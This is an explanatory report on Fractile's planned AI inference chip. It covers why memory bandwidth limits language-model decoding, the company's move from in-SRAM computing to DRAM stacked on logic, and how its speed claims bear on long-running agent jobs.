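# Fractile's AI inference chip

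## Why memory limits the speed of AI inference

Fractile, a company in London and Bristol, is designing a chip that stacks memory directly on the circuits that compute. The aim is to run large AI models much faster than graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that do most of this work today. The UK government's Sovereign AI fund and the British Business Bank backed the company in November 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026). Their investment was part of a $720 million round led by Thrive Capital, Founders Fund, Lightspeed and Redpoint (Evertiq, *UK chip startup Fractile raises $720 million in Series C*, 2026). No production chip exists yet, but the company plans its first for 2027 (Stanciuc, *London’s Fractile raises $720M for memory-first AI chips and hits $7B valuation*, 2026).

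Fractile's chip is for inference, which means running a trained AI model to produce output. The company is betting that arithmetic is no longer the scarce resource in this work. The research group Epoch AI likewise finds that the bottleneck in inference is often memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that can move between memory and the computing circuits. This bottleneck results from how a language model produces text.

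### Prefill and decode

A language model processes text as tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. When a user sends a prompt, the hardware first processes all of it in a phase called prefill. Because all the prompt's tokens are already available, the chip can work on them in parallel. It can load each of the model's parameters (the billions of numbers set during training) from memory and use it for every token in the prompt, so the speed of arithmetic usually limits prefill.

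The model then generates its answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode. Memory bandwidth usually limits the speed of this phase. Ma and Patterson point out in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) that the two phases differ so much that operators often run them on separate servers.

In each decode step, the chip converts the newest token into a list of numbers and passes the list through the model's layers in order. Each layer has two parts, a feed-forward network and attention. The feed-forward network holds most of the parameters in a conventional model, and it multiplies the list by large tables of them. Attention relates the new token to everything before it. It computes a "key" and a "value" for each token, roughly a label and its content, then compares the new token with the keys of all earlier tokens and blends their values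 according to the match. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change, so the system keeps them in a store called the KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows by one entry per layer with every token, and each step reads all of it again.

After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. The next step needs that token as input, so it cannot start early. Several chips can split the work of a single step, but they cannot work on the fiftieth token until the forty-ninth is known. Ma and Patterson consider this dependence a root cause of the hardware problem. They think inference hardware could be much simpler with a method that avoided it, as diffusion does for images by producing the whole output at once and then refining it.

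The quantities involved are large. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, work them out for Llama 3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter the model occupies 140 GB. When the system serves one user, every decode step reads all 140 GB, uses each parameter once, for one multiplication and one addition, and has to read it again for the next token. The KV cache comes on top. Its size in bytes is

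2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2,

where the first 2 stands for a key and a value and the last for two bytes per number. (Heads are parallel copies of the attention calculation.) For Llama 3 70B this comes to about a third of a megabyte per token: 1.3 GB for a context of 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for 128,000. The older GPT-3 keeps separate keys and values for every head, where Llama shares them among groups of heads, and a 128,000-token cache for GPT-3 would take 618 GB against 350 GB for the parameters. GPT-3 could never handle so long a text; Patel and Singh include the figure to show how the cache scales.

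*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compares two small models of nearly the same configuration, run on an Intel server processor one request at a time. BERT-Base processes all its tokens together, much as in prefill, while GPT-2 generates them one by one. The two needed about the same amount of arithmetic, but GPT-2 took far longer because it moved orders of magnitude more data to and from memory. The models are old and the processor was not a GPU, but the same mechanism applies to newer models running on GPUs.

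Software can reduce the amount of data that must be read from memory. Patel and Singh describe methods that store parameters in three or four bits instead of sixteen with little loss of accuracy, which would shrink Llama 3 70B to around 35 GB. They also describe attention designs that cut the KV cache about tenfold. These savings speed up decode on any hardware, including GPUs.

### Bandwidth, capacity and the kinds of memory

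Memory capacity is the number of bytes a memory can hold, which determines whether the parameters and caches fit. Bandwidth determines how quickly the chip can read them during each step. A memory can have high capacity but low bandwidth, or the reverse, and much of AI chip design consists of trading one for the other.

SRAM stores each bit in a small circuit of transistors on the logic chip, beside the arithmetic circuits, so its bandwidth is very high. But it takes up a lot of area per bit, and a chip filled with it holds far less than a large model needs. Groq and Cerebras, two American chip companies, built processors that relied on SRAM alone (Cerebras used an entire silicon wafer as one chip). Ma and Patterson write that language models soon outgrew both designs, and that both companies later had to add external DRAM.

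DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge, which makes it slower but much denser and cheaper. It normally comes on chips separate from the processor, and the connection between them limits how fast data can move. In Ma and Patterson's comparison, a standard DDR5 module, which plugs into a server's circuit board, holds 64 GB and delivers 51 GB per second. At a single module's rate, reading all the parameters of Llama 3 70B once would take nearly three seconds.

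High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is also DRAM, but with many more wires. Manufacturers stack up to sixteen DRAM dies (a die is a single piece of silicon) and connect them vertically. A 48 GB HBM4 stack, running at the same speed per wire as the DDR5 module, delivers 1,638 GB per second, which is 32 times the module's bandwidth from three-quarters of its capacity. The bandwidth is higher because the stack has 2,048 data lines and the module has 64, according to Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips*. A circuit board cannot carry 2,048 lines to a chip because its wires are too wide and too far apart. Current AI GPUs therefore have their HBM stacks inside the processor's package, beside the compute die and less than a tenth of a millimetre from it. The stacks and the compute die rest on an interposer, a slab of silicon that carries the wires between them. Nvidia's Rubin generation has eight HBM4 stacks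 per GPU.

In Ma and Patterson's table, the bandwidth of an HBM stack rises from 128 GB per second at its introduction in 2013 to 2,048 by 2026, and its maximum capacity rises from 4 to 64 gibibytes. Because both grow sixteenfold, reading a full stack once still takes about 34 milliseconds, and an operator who fills the extra capacity with a bigger model gets no faster decode. HBM's price per gigabyte also rose by 35% from 2023 to 2025, while that of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. Moving data farther also takes more energy. Patel and Singh put one 64-bit read from off-chip DRAM at 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation, though these figures are for an old manufacturing process.

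Mixture-of-experts models reduce the memory bandwidth needed to generate each token, but not the memory capacity needed to hold the model. Such a model divides its feed-forward networks into "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion parameters, of which 12.9 billion are active for any one token. A single user's decode step therefore reads about 26 GB of parameters instead of 93 GB, but all 93 GB must stay in memory because the next token may need different experts. DeepSeek-V3, a larger model of this type, has 256 experts.

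### Batching

Reading 140 GB to produce one token is wasteful if other users are waiting for tokens from the same model. Operators therefore decode many requests together, as a batch, and apply each parameter they read to all of them. Batching does not reduce the amount of cache read per request, because each request uses only its own KV cache. The total amount of cache to read therefore grows in proportion to the batch size. The table applies Patel and Singh's sizes for Llama 3 70B to a batch of 64.

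| Requests decoded together | Context of each request | Parameters read per step | KV caches read per step | Data read per token produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 tokens | 140 GB | 1.3 GB | 141 GB |
| 64 | 4,000 tokens | 140 GB | 83 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 1 | 128,000 tokens | 140 GB | 43 GB | 183 GB |
| 64 | 128,000 tokens | 140 GB | 2,746 GB | 45 GB |

If memory traffic alone determines the speed, a step for 64 short requests takes 1.6 times as long as a step for one. Each user's text appears at a little under two-thirds of the speed, but the system as a whole produces 40 times as much text in the same time. This greatly reduces the cost of each request for an operator who pays for the hardware by the hour. The saving is much smaller with long contexts, because the step takes almost 16 times as long and total output only quadruples. The caches for 64 long requests would also fill 57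 HBM4 stacks of 48 GB each, so memory capacity is a constraint too.

At large batch sizes, the time spent on arithmetic is no longer negligible. Gholami and colleagues note that a large batch turns decode into the same kind of calculation as prefill, with each parameter reused many times. Memory is therefore the limit for small batches and for attention over long contexts, but less so for a system that batches as many short requests as it can. Operators choose the batch size, and a larger batch usually raises total output but gives each user fewer tokens per second.

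### How far arithmetic has outgrown bandwidth

Processors became short of data as their arithmetic sped up more than their memory. *The memory performance gap* compares Intel's Pentium Pro, from 1996, with AMD's EPYC 9755, a server processor from 2025. The Pentium Pro could do 0.2 billion operations per second and read 0.52 billion bytes per second, or more than two bytes for every operation. The EPYC can do about 19 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Decoding for a single user at two bytes per parameter needs roughly one operation per byte, so on these peak figures it would have used all of the Pentium Pro's arithmetic capacity but would use only about a twentieth of the EPYC's.

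The size of the gap between chip performance and memory bandwidth depends on what is measured. Walter Goodwin, Fractile's founder, says that chip performance has risen about a millionfold in 25 years and memory bandwidth only about 40 times, a 25,000-fold difference. He told the *Financial Times* that today's leading models are "drinking through a straw". Other estimates of the gap are much smaller.

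| Source | Hardware and period | Growth in arithmetic | Growth in bandwidth | Yearly rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Patterson | Nvidia GPUs, 64-bit arithmetic, 2012–2022 | 80× | 17× | 55% and 33% |
| Gholami and colleagues | Server hardware against DRAM, 20 years | 60,000× | 100× | 73% and 26% |
| *The memory performance gap* | One processor socket, 1996–2025 | 55,000× | 1,100× | 46% and 27% |
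| Goodwin, as Stanciuc reports | Not specified, 25 years | 1,000,000× | 40× | 74% and 16% |

A small part of the difference comes from compounding over a longer period. Over 25 years, Ma and Patterson's rates would give a gap of about 50-fold. Their figures also cover only 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need but language models do not. AI chips gained much of their speed by moving to shorter numbers. Gholami and colleagues estimate that the move to 16 bits alone increased speed more than tenfold. The GPU figures therefore understate the gap for inference.

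Goodwin's millionfold increase in arithmetic is in line with Gholami and colleagues, whose yearly rate is almost the same. His 40-fold increase in bandwidth is the outlier, and Stanciuc's report does not specify which chips or which kind of bandwidth it describes. The figure probably refers to something narrower than all the data a processor can read at once. Processors have gained bandwidth largely by reading from more memory in parallel. The EPYC's 576 GB per second, for example, is the combined bandwidth of eleven DDR5 modules. One such module has only about 100 times the Pentium Pro's bandwidth, which is much closer to Goodwin's 40 than the 1,100 for the whole socket. But decode on a GPU uses all the HBM stacks together, so a comparison with GPUs should use the bandwidth of the whole package. The 25,000-fold gap is therefore a poor guide to how much a better memory could gain, even though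 arithmetic has grown faster than bandwidth by every count in the table.

One reason for the trend is geometrical. On a flat chip, compute grows with the area while connections grow with the edge, as a reader's comment on the 2023 forum post *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* points out. Doubling the sides of a square die makes room for four times the arithmetic but only twice the border for wires to memory. HBM stacks sit beside the processor, so their data has to cross that border, which Ma and Patterson call the shoreline. Memory on top of the processor can use the whole face of the die instead.

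## What Fractile has said about its design

In 2024 and 2025, Fractile said its chip would do arithmetic inside SRAM. In 2026 it began to describe the quite different chip it now plans, which stacks DRAM on logic. Press reports have mistaken each design for the other, so the date of each statement matters.

### Arithmetic inside SRAM, 2024–2025

Fractile came out of stealth in July 2024 with a press release that described two ways to build better inference hardware (Fractile, 2024). One is to specialise in a narrow workload, which is risky because AI models change faster than anyone can design and manufacture a chip. The other, which Fractile chose, is to change how a chip carries out its basic operations. The company said that "novel circuits" would execute 99.99% of the operations in inference, and that the key was a shift to in-memory compute. The model's parameters would stay in the memory,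 which would also do the arithmetic.

Goodwin explained the idea by comparison with Groq, whose chips hold SRAM next to the arithmetic circuits. According to Kahn (2024), in *Startup with ‘radical’ concept for AI chips emerges from stealth*, Goodwin said Fractile was going a step further and combining memory and processing in a single component. XPU.pub's *Fractile Computes in Memory for AI Inference* is a little more specific: Fractile was building custom multiply-accumulate circuits that also store state. A multiply-accumulate circuit multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. A language model spends nearly all its arithmetic on this one operation, because multiplying a list of numbers (a vector) by a table of parameters (a matrix) consists of nothing else. Each output is a sum of products,

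y = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …,

where the x's are the inputs and the w's are one column of the table.

A conventional chip reads the parameters out of memory and sends them to separate multipliers. An SRAM array is a grid of cells, each holding one bit. A wire called the word line runs along each row and selects it, and a wire called the bit line runs down each column and carries the bits out. The chip normally selects one row at a time, but for in-memory computing it activates many rows at once and uses the columns to add. In a small example, the inputs are 2, 3 and 1, and the parameters are 5, 3 and 6, with each parameter stored as three bits in its own row.

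| Row | Input (binary) | Parameter | 4s column | 2s column | 1s column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (10) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 (11) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 (01) | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The array then works through the inputs one bit at a time:

1. It applies the last bit of every input to that input's row. The last bits are 0, 1 and 1, so rows 2 and 3 are active.
2. Each cell multiplies its stored bit by the bit on its row. The product of two bits is 1 only when both are 1, so a single logic gate or a few transistors can do it.
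3. Each column adds its products. The sums are 1, 2 and 1.
4. A circuit at the edge of the array multiplies the sums by 4, 2 and 1 and adds them, which gives 9.
5. The array repeats this with the next bit of each input. Rows 1 and 2 are now active, the column sums are 1, 1 and 2, and the result is 8. This bit stands for twos, so the 8 counts double.

The total is 9 + 16 = 25, which is 2×5 + 3×3 + 1×6. A real array has many more rows, and many groups of columns that each compute a different output at the same time. If all the parameters fit in the arrays, the number of passes depends on how many bits each input has, not on how many parameters there are.

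Digital and analogue versions differ in how they add. A digital array has a logic gate at each cell and a tree of adders for each column. Its sums are exact, but the adders take up area. In a typical analogue array, each cell whose product is 1 draws a small current from the bit line. The currents add up on the wire without adders, and a converter turns the total into a number. This saves a lot of energy and circuitry, but the converter has to distinguish a sum of 57 from 58 by a slight difference in current.

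Accuracy is the main weakness of the analogue approach. In *NAND-Net*, Choi, Choi and colleagues point out that a transistor's current does not rise in proportion to its gate voltage, which distorts calculations that rely on that current. *In-memory Multibit Multiplication and Accumulation Based on an Automatic Pulse Generation Circuit* adds that analogue results shift with temperature, supply voltage and small manufacturing variations. Its proposed circuit encodes the sum in the timing of a pulse and reads it with a counter, a compromise between the analogue and digital approaches. Digital designs can also handle the number formats of current AI models. For example, the macro in SUTD's *An FP8 format compute-in-memory macro with domino logic* multiplies 8-bit floating-point numbers and keeps the results in 16 bits.

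Fractile has not said whether its SRAM circuits are digital or analogue. In January 2025, when Pat Gelsinger's investment became public, The Stack's *Former Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger invests in British AI hardware startup Fractile* reported that the outlet could not establish which method the company used and had asked it. Fractile did say that its circuits would work with unmodified foundry processes, the standard manufacturing recipes that chip factories offer every customer. That suggests ordinary transistors rather than the flash or resistive memory cells that some other in-memory chips use, but engineers can build both digital and analogue SRAM circuits from ordinary transistors.

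### The rest of the SRAM chip

Fractile needed a more conventional processor for the steps of a language model that are not matrix multiplications, such as turning attention scores into weights that sum to one. In October 2024 it licensed a vector processor core from the Taiwanese firm Andes. The core applies the same instruction to many numbers at once and uses RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. Andes Technology (2024) said that Fractile would connect the core to the in-memory circuits using Andes's tool for adding custom instructions. Goodwin said Fractile also wanted the core because models can change overnight while chips take years, and a vector processor can be reprogrammed with software after the chip is finished.

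Fractile chose its manufacturing process because of the SRAM, which would fill a good part of the chip. In *CEO interview*, an article from early 2025, Goodwin told Flaherty that the company was using a "relatively advanced" process but not the leading edge. SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking from one process generation to the next, while the price per square millimetre of silicon has risen sharply, so the newest process would have cost Fractile more and added little memory. Goodwin also expected startups that copy Nvidia's approach, with GPU-like chips and HBM, to get access to new processes six to twelve months after Nvidia.

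The other argument for the design was low power. Goodwin told Flaherty that in-memory computing allows dies that draw few watts per square millimetre, and that power consumption stops operators from packing more GPUs into a unit. One Nvidia rack of 72 GPUs already draws 120 kilowatts and needs custom cooling. A cooler chip would let Fractile fit more silicon, and so more SRAM, into the same space. Goodwin added the condition that "you need dense memory".

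A large model would have to be spread over many of Fractile's chips, so XPU.pub expected the company to build some kind of link between them. It also recalled Tesla's D1, a chip for the Dojo supercomputer with a block of memory beside each of its 354 cores. The on-chip memory proved too small, and Tesla had to add HBM. The KV cache makes the problem worse because, unlike the parameters, it changes with every token. In their 2024 press releases, Fractile and Andes discussed only the movement of parameters and did not say where the cache would go.

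In an early 2025 interview, Goodwin said he expected a "hundred-fold increase in effective bandwidth". Network World published the interview, and GIXtools' *Startup Fractile tackles AI inference bottlenecks with new chip design* reproduces it. The bandwidth is "effective" because parameters that stay in memory do not cross any interface, so the figure presumably compares the chip with the bandwidth a conventional processor would need to do the same work. The figure came from modelling, since Fractile had by then designed the hardware and simulated its behaviour.

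### Patents

In a July 2024 press release, Fractile said it had filed patents "protecting key circuits and its unique approach to in-memory compute". It gave no patent numbers or titles, and press coverage does not cite a published patent. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after its first filing, so anything Fractile had filed by July 2024 and not withdrawn should have become public by early 2026, though perhaps under an inventor's name. Going by the company's description, those patents would describe the SRAM circuits. Fractile has not said whether it has filed any on stacked DRAM.

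### The change to stacked DRAM, 2026

In May 2025 Goodwin was still describing a chip that fused memory and inference, according to Tech.eu's *We are sprinting towards implementation of our first chip* (2025). The description had changed by 13 May 2026, when Fractile announced a $220 million funding round and Goodwin told the *Wall Street Journal* that the chip uses neither HBM nor on-chip SRAM. SiliconANGLE's *British inference chip startup Fractile bags $220M to accelerate token consumption* (2026) reports the remark, concludes that the design must be entirely novel, and notes that the company was keeping its specifications secret.

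Goodwin most likely meant that SRAM is not the chip's main memory, which stores the parameters and the KV cache. If so, he was distinguishing the chip from GPUs, from designs like Groq's and from Fractile's own earlier plan. A chip with no SRAM at all would be very odd, because practically every processor keeps some beside its arithmetic circuits, in caches and buffers that hold data briefly before use, and cores like the one from Andes normally include it.

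Other outlets missed the change. On the same day, The Next Web's *Fractile raises $220m to take its in-memory-compute inference chip into production* (2026) described a chip that multiplies matrices inside SRAM cells, which removes most of the dependence on DRAM. Six months later, the company said nearly the opposite. The article also repeats performance figures from the 2024 press release, so its technical description may come from older material too. Goodwin's statement to the *Journal* is better evidence of the design in May, because it is specific and consistent with everything the company has said since.

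The replacement became public in November 2026. In a LinkedIn post quoted by Evertiq, Fractile described "a uniquely close co-design of DRAM and logic stacked in 3D". It said the stack has far better bandwidth than HBM and enough capacity for the largest models at long context. Phil Chambers of Balderton, one of the investors, said the DRAM sits directly on top of the logic. Stanciuc adds that the DRAM is custom and that the company hopes to avoid the HBM shortage that constrains many of its competitors.

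The November post does not mention SRAM or explain why the design changed. It presents the stack as the result of a bet on speed the company made at its founding. Some later reports date the new design to the founding as well. Nexithon Technologies' *Fractile's $720M Series C and the UK bid for AI inference silicon* (2026), for example, describes the company's 2022 pitch as stacking DRAM on logic. But in 2024 Fractile was promoting computation inside the memory, which Flaherty's interview from early 2025 identifies as SRAM.

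Goodwin's remarks from early 2025 suggest some likely reasons. SRAM was no longer getting much denser while models and their contexts kept growing, which favoured DRAM. Mixture-of-experts models were probably another consideration. Goodwin told Flaherty that DeepSeek's success with them had implications for how best to put hardware together, but did not say what those were. In an in-memory design, every stored parameter has its own share of the arithmetic circuits, so with a model like Mixtral 8×7B, nearly three-quarters of those circuits would be idle while the chip served a single user. With a separate memory, a designer can add capacity for the inactive experts without adding arithmetic circuits. These reasons are inferred from what Goodwin said at the time, and the company may have had others, such as the results of its test chips.

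### In-memory and near-memory computing

The old design used in-memory computing, which means doing the arithmetic inside the memory array, or at least on the same die as the memory. The new one uses near-memory computing, in which the arithmetic and the memory are on separate dies placed very close together. TechInsights' *Merging Memory and Compute* lists several forms of in-memory computing, including adding logic to each memory cell and having the memory element itself perform the calculation. It also notes that in-memory computing is difficult with DRAM because factories make DRAM and logic by different processes. Stacking avoids this problem because factories can make each die by the process that suits it.

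Fractile's SRAM design was in-memory computing in the strictest sense, but the stacked design, as far as the company has described it, is near-memory computing. Data still has to leave the DRAM to reach circuits on another die, though it travels only a very short distance, over connections spread across the whole face of the chip. The densest way to make those connections is hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts of two dies directly. Fractile has not said whether it uses hybrid bonding. Custom DRAM could in principle do some arithmetic itself, but nothing in the November post suggests this.

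In an earlier interview, published by the trade outlet DCD and republished by BeBeez as *AI chip startup Fractile is grappling with the inference time concept* (2025), Goodwin said near-memory computing is good for raising bandwidth but does not raise the number of operations a chip can do per watt, so heat still limits the chip. (He seems to have used "near-memory" loosely, to include chips that put more memory on the same die as the processor.) He thought in-memory computing, which Fractile was building, could achieve "far, far, far" more because it dealt with power as well as bandwidth. Gelsinger gave the same two reasons for investing.

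This objection to the stacked design is strongest for prefill and for decode with large batches, where arithmetic uses much of the power. When a chip decodes for only a few users, fetching parameters from off-chip DRAM takes far more energy than multiplying them. Shortening the path between memory and compute can therefore save a good deal of energy in decode, even if the arithmetic circuits are no more efficient than a GPU's. But stacking also places the DRAM against the die that produces the heat, and DRAM works less well when it gets hot. In 2024 Fractile was aiming for 20 times as many operations per watt as any other system that it knew of. The November post does not repeat that target.

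The change also affects manufacturing, because custom DRAM stacked on logic requires a DRAM manufacturer and a packaging firm as well as a foundry. Goodwin told DCD that Fractile wanted to be "as normal as possible" in manufacturing, using standard processes to make radical circuits. Its test chips used processes from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. Nexithon Technologies notes that Fractile has not named a foundry or a packaging partner for the product.

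### Servers, racks and software

Fractile has also expanded what it plans to sell. In early 2025 Goodwin told Flaherty that the core product was the chip and its software. The company was drawing up reference designs for systems up to a full rack, but it did not want to lock in cloud providers, which have their own architectures. By February 2026 it was planning to build systems itself. BusinessCloud's *Fractile to invest £100m to scale AI chip production* (2026) reports plans for a software testing lab and for a hardware facility in Bristol that would assemble Fractile's chips into complete AI systems. In May the company spoke of getting its "first chips and systems" to customers, in a statement reproduced in Evertiq's *Fractile raises $220M to build next generation of inference hardware* (2026). SiliconANGLE reports that the hardware will fit in a standard server rack.

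One reason to design whole systems is that the new memory is useful only if the rest of the machine is fast enough. A large model may still need several chips, which must exchange results at every layer for every token. Slow links between the chips would replace memory as the bottleneck, and Fractile has not described those links.

Software has been part of Fractile's plan from the start. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and earlier chip startups lost potential customers because their own tools were poor. Goodwin told Kahn that Fractile had learned from their mistake and was building its software alongside the hardware. He argued that the software could be simpler than CUDA, because much of CUDA makes up for GPUs not being designed specifically for AI. He was talking about the SRAM chip, but a chip with separate DRAM has to schedule the movement of data between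 memory and logic, much as a GPU does, so the software may be less simple than he promised. Nexithon Technologies mentions a compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the chip, and points out that software determines how much of the bandwidth a model actually uses.

Sacra's investor profile, *Fractile*, gives the most detailed description of the software. According to Sacra, the hardware is a card for PCIe, the standard expansion slot in servers, and has its own instruction set alongside RISC-V. Customers could keep using PyTorch, the most common framework for AI models, and vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs that many operators use to serve them. Fractile's software would manage the KV cache, schedule requests and monitor whole racks. A simulator would let customers start adapting their programs before the chip exists. Much of this is plausible for any new inference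 chip, but the profile is carelessly written, and its details need confirmation from the company. It places the company's headquarters in "Newbury, India" and lists a supply of HBM among the things Fractile needs, although Goodwin had said the chip does not use HBM.

### What remains undisclosed

Fractile has published almost no numbers about the stacked chip. The few details it gave in 2024 and 2025, such as the type of manufacturing process, applied to the SRAM design and may no longer hold.

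| Specification | What is public about the stacked design |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity | Enough for the largest models at long context, according to Fractile; no figure |
| Memory bandwidth | Much higher than HBM, according to Fractile; no figure |
| DRAM | Custom, on top of the logic; no manufacturer or number of layers |
| Connection between the dies | No method or density |
| Logic process | None named |
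| Power and cooling | No figure |
| Arithmetic | No speed or number formats |
| Links between chips | No description |
| Complete system | Fits a standard rack; no number of chips |

Several of these gaps make the company's main claim hard to assess. "Better than HBM" could mean better than one stack of HBM or better than the eight stacks on a current Nvidia GPU. Capacity "to run the world's largest models" could describe a single chip, a server or a full rack. The number of DRAM layers matters because the memory can't cover more area than the logic die beneath it, so adding layers is the main way to increase each chip's capacity. Fractile also hasn't said whether the product still uses any of the in-memory circuits it developed before 2026.

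## The work the chip is meant for and the speed Fractile claims

Fractile has described the work it wants the chip to do in more detail than the chip itself. The chip is meant for AI systems that generate very long outputs, often running for hours or days before anyone reads a result. Fractile says it can run them much faster than GPUs, though the speedup it claims has fallen from 100 times in 2024 to 10 times in November 2026.

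### From slow answers to month-long jobs

In July 2024, operators mostly ran the largest models at about human reading speed and had them answer straight away. Fractile argued that faster hardware would let a model do more work before answering. In chain-of-thought prompting, for example, the model writes out intermediate steps, and in tree search it tries several continuations and follows the most promising. Both methods generate many tokens that the user may never read. Fractile expected them to make the same models' answers much better, comparable to those of a model from two years later. It also listed drug discovery, climate modelling and video generation as uses.

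Later that year OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In the interview that BeBeez republished, Goodwin called it the best model in the world, "but you have to wait 15 seconds for ...". He argued that performance depends on the underlying model's quality and how much computation it spends on each answer, so a faster chip can either shorten the wait or improve the answer. According to GIXtools, he said an operator could serve users 100 times faster, or answer at the same rate and have the model "think 100 times harder".

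The waits Goodwin talks about have since grown from seconds to months. VKTR, a technology news site, quotes him as wanting to cut "days, weeks, months" to something much shorter. Agents run most of these long jobs. They are models that repeatedly write code or a plan, run a tool and read the result. VKTR lists coding assistants, drug discovery, materials research and business agents with long contexts. At a conference in Lisbon in 2025, Goodwin cited Google's AI co-scientist, a research project whose agents ran for weeks. According to Web Summit's *Next generation AI compute* (2025), an AI-generated summary of the talk, he expected future models to generate hundreds of millions of tokens and to need at least 100 times today's output speed.

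Sacra adds that the chip should serve many such jobs at once, each with a long context. An agent's context grows with everything it reads or writes, unless the software discards or summarises older material.

### Why Goodwin rejected local devices

Most companies working on in-memory computing have put their chips into low-power "edge" devices, meaning hardware outside data centres. Goodwin gave Flaherty several reasons for targeting data centres instead. Even the smallest system that can run a large model at a given speed is very expensive, and a single owner would leave it idle most of the time, so it makes sense to share it among many cloud customers. Such a system would also produce millions of tokens per second in total, and he saw no demand for that at the edge. He added that the two markets need very different architectures, which makes it hard for a company to start with edge devices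 and move up to data centres.

Goodwin was talking about the SRAM design, and stacked DRAM should reduce the number of chips a large model needs. But the largest models would still need far more memory than a phone or laptop has, and the argument about sharing the cost applies to any expensive machine.

### A hundred million tokens

Goodwin put numbers on the problem in a May 2026 blog post, which BusinessCloud quotes at length. He wrote that today's models already produce up to 100 million tokens on the hardest problems, and that they tend to run at about 40 tokens per second on existing chips. A single output of this length would take

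100,000,000 ÷ 40 = 2,500,000 seconds, or about 29 days.

Goodwin wants to reduce the month to a day, which he says takes about 1,200 tokens per second:

100,000,000 ÷ 1,200 ≈ 83,000 seconds, or about 23 hours.

Both calculations assume that the 100 million tokens form one chain, in which each token can be generated only after the one before it. Present models can't produce such a chain in a single response. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, writes at most 128,000 tokens per response and accepts a context of up to a million, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. It would need at least 782 responses to write 100 million tokens, and its context could hold only 1% of them. An agent that writes this much has to pass notes, files or summaries from one response to the next. Responses that don't depend on each other can run at the same time.

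If the job were split among thirty agents running in parallel at 40 tokens per second, each would write 3.3 million tokens and they would also finish in 23 hours. GPUs handle this well because they can decode the thirty agents as a batch, using each read of the model's parameters for all of them. A single chain can't be batched with itself, so it runs only as fast as the hardware can serve one request.

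Most jobs combine work that can be done in parallel with work that has to be done in sequence. If a tenth of the 100 million tokens have to come one after another, that part alone takes 2.9 days at 40 tokens per second, however many agents share the rest. The minimum time for a job is the number of tokens in its longest chain of dependent steps divided by the tokens per second per user.

Some of Fractile's target jobs do contain long chains. An agent fixing a bug changes the code, runs the tests and uses the result to decide what to try next, so it has to take the steps in order. Long mathematical arguments are similar. In *Building the next generation of inference hardware*, Aydin Senkut, whose firm Felicis invested in Fractile, compares the work of today's leading models to Andrew Wiles's years on Fermat's Last Theorem. Even Wiles's work could have been done partly in parallel, because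 several agents could have explored his dead ends at once, though each would have learned less from the others' failures.

Drug and materials research is often easier to divide among agents. Senkut expects drug discovery systems to "explore vastly more hypotheses", and each agent can examine a different one. This work needs high total output at a low cost per token much more than it needs fast individual agents. Large software projects fall in between. Agents can write different modules in parallel, but somebody has to settle the design first and fit the modules together afterwards. Tree search can explore the branches at each level in parallel, but each level has to wait for the one above.

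Faster output also doesn't shorten the time an agent spends waiting for its tools. If a coding agent spends a fifth of its time running tests and the rest generating tokens, making output 30 times faster makes the whole job only 4.4 times faster. The overall speedup is even smaller in drug discovery whenever the next step depends on a laboratory experiment.

The speed therefore matters most for people waiting at a screen, and for coding and reasoning jobs that have a long chain of dependent steps and use quick tools. For the other uses Fractile lists, the claim of lower cost matters more.

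### How fast leading models run now

Goodwin's figure of 40 tokens per second is a little low for the standard service of a leading model in 2026, and well below what some operators offer. Claude Opus 5 generates 52.8 tokens per second and has a fast mode at roughly 2.5 times that speed. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, reached 230 tokens per second per user running the open model DeepSeek V3.2 on the open-source serving program vLLM. vLLM's developers write on their blog that this is more than four times what most providers report for the same model, which puts most providers below 58 tokens per second.

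Smaller models are often faster. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) lists speeds measured by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis as of June 2026. The table applies these speeds to Goodwin's example, assuming that one model could write all 100 million tokens without a break.

| Model or figure | Tokens per second per user | Time for 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
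| Goodwin's figure for existing chips | 40 | 29 days |
| Claude Opus 5, standard | 52.8 | 22 days |
| Claude Opus 5, fast mode | about 132 | 8.8 days |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 222 | 5.2 days |
| DeepSeek V3.2, DigitalOcean's best | 230 | 5.0 days |
| gpt-oss-120b | 358 | 3.2 days |
| Mercury 2 | 1,075 | 26 hours |
| Fractile's target | 1,200 | 23 hours |

Mercury 2 nearly reaches Fractile's target because it is a diffusion model and does not generate tokens one by one. But the fastest models are not the most capable. One 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* ranks Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 highest for intelligence, and Celeris-1 and Mercury 2.5 highest for output speed. Another edition, in which Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead for intelligence, reports speed in minutes per task. That is closer to what Goodwin cares about, since a model that needs half as many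 tokens for a job finishes it in half the time on the same chip.

These figures are only a rough guide to GPU speed, because Google runs Gemini largely on its own chips (TPUs) and Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Speed tests also tend to use much shorter contexts than a month-long job would build up, and decoding slows as the KV cache grows. For an agent with several hundred thousand tokens of context, 40 tokens per second may be a fair figure.

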